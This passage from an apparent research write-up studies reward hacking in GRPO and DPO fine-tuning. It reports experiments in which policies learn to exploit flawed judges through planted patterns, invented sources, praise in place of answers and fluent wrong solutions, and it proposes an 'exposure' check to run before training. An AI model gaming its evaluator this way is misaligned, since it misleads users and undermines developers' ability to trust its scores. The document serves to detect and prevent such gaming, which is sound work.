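In all six runs, exploitation began first for the pattern with the higher exposure. Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, and it did not begin within 300 steps for any pattern with an exposure below 1.92. In the six later runs, exploitation always began within the predicted range, but earlier than its centre.

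### Why it happened only on hard prompts

Each starting policy trained on either hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, or easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems. Some patterns on the easy problems did not spread despite exposures of up to 9.4.

GRPO gives an accepted response a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. At the start of training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about one in five responses to hard problems and nearly two in three responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that it would still have more than twice the advantage without the division by the standard deviation. Part of the difference could come from the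 problems themselves, because the hard and easy sets drew on different sources.

The covariance from the earlier sections helps to explain the same result. Let p be a pattern's frequency, f its false-positive rate and q₀ the share of all responses that the judge accepts. With yes/no rewards, the covariance between the pattern and the reward is

p · f − p · q₀ = p ( f − q₀ )

The first term is the exposure of one response. The second is the reward the pattern would receive if the judge accepted it as often as it accepts the policy's average response. A pattern spreads only if f is greater than q₀. A pattern that the judge accepts half the time would spread on hard problems where q₀ is 20% and shrink on easy ones where it is 65%. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of this measure, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better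 than exposure did, mainly because it ranked the patterns on easy problems lower.

### Later exploits and other limits

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later replaced the first, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once the first pattern makes up most of each group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's rate. Another pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still writes it. In all six runs where a second exploit appeared, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

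This makes it hard to fix an evaluator one flaw at a time. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each, and the policy still exploited some pattern every time. In the two runs where the rule blocked the original exploit, the policy found another only 10 and 20 steps later than it had found the original. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

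The experiments used one small policy, 14 known patterns and mathematics problems with integer answers. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would normally expect. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used one of the most vulnerable judges. The study therefore provides good evidence about which pattern becomes dominant once several are present, but very little about how often such patterns arise naturally.

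The errors that fooled Wang's judges were ordinary wrong solutions written in a fluent style. They did not have to be planted in the policies, because small policies produce them all the time, and judges without a reference answer often accept them. On open-ended prompts, where no reference answer exists, flaws of this kind may be a more common risk than strange strings of text. But nobody has yet tested whether exposure predicts which of these flaws will spread.

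### A check to run before training

These results suggest a check that a developer can make with the starting policy, the evaluator and a modest number of independent labels.

1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred training prompts, with the same settings as in training, and score them with the evaluator exactly as training will.
2. Look at the spread of scores within each prompt. Count the groups in which all scores are equal, and score some responses twice to see whether the differences are larger than the noise.
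3. Have people, an answer key or a different kind of checker label a random sample of the responses, plus extra ones from among the highest-scoring.
4. Sort the bad responses that the evaluator accepted by what they have in common. For each such feature, multiply its frequency by its rate of false acceptance.
5. Compare each feature's acceptance rate with the evaluator's average for the same prompts, since only features above the average should spread.

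These made-up figures show why the last step matters. The evaluator accepts 25% of all responses, and each GRPO step uses 256 responses. For simplicity, every response with one of these features is bad.

| Feature of the bad responses | Frequency | False acceptance | Exposure per step | Frequency × (false acceptance − 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 2% | 60% | 3.1 | +0.70% |
| Praise in place of an answer | 0.3% | 95% | 0.7 | +0.21% |
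| Vague answer | 10% | 20% | 5.1 | −0.50% |

Vague answers have the highest exposure, but the evaluator accepts them less often than the average response, so training should make them rarer. Invented sources are the most urgent problem, followed by praise. The evaluator accepts praise at a high rate, so it could become dominant later, as the second patterns did in Lyu and colleagues' runs. With graded scores, the same calculation uses the average score of responses with the feature minus the average score of all responses to the same prompts.

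As in the long training runs, the labels must come from a source that does not share the evaluator's weaknesses. Someone should also read the high-scoring responses to look for faults that nobody thought to count.

Sample size limits what the check can rule out. If a pattern does not appear in n samples, its true frequency is probably below 3/n. With 4,000 samples, that limit is 0.075%, which at 256 responses per step means an exposure of at most 0.19. With 500 samples, the limit is 0.6%, and the exposure could be as high as 1.5. Rare patterns are more dangerous in longer runs. If Lyu and colleagues' formula is extended far beyond their data, a pattern with an exposure of 0.19 would take off after roughly 1,600 steps. A developer planning a long run should therefore repeat the check on responses from saved versions of the policy, especially since exposure measured at the start does not predict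 later exploits.

### How far the check applies to DPO

Neither Wang nor Lyu and colleagues trained with DPO, so we can only infer how their results apply to it. In offline DPO, the samples are fixed before training. A developer can therefore inspect the pairs and count how many have a flawed response marked as chosen, instead of estimating what the policy will produce later.

Exposure still helps predict that count. Suppose that 1.2% of responses have a flaw that the evaluator misses, and that it scores any such response above all the others. With five samples per prompt, about 6% of the chosen responses would be flawed. With 200 samples, 91% would be. The real figures would be lower if good responses sometimes scored higher, but a flaw that rarely appears in the chosen responses with five samples can still appear in most of them when a developer samples many more.

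The prompt's difficulty would also matter in DPO, because a flawed response has fewer good responses to compete with on a hard prompt. If a yes/no judge accepts only the flawed response, that response is certain to be chosen. If the judge also accepts five good responses and a random draw breaks the tie, the chance is one in six. Unlike in GRPO, the flawed response doesn't get a larger update on a hard prompt, because DPO gives every pair the same initial weight.

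The main difference between GRPO and offline DPO is that GRPO has a feedback loop. A rewarded pattern becomes more frequent, so it earns more rewards in the next step. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the number of bad pairs cannot grow. Removing bad pairs before training therefore has a more lasting effect than blocking one pattern in GRPO. However, it does not cover responses outside the pairs, which DPO can make more likely through likelihood displacement. Semi-online and iterative DPO reintroduce the feedback loop each time they sample new responses, so a developer would need to check each new batch for bad pairs.
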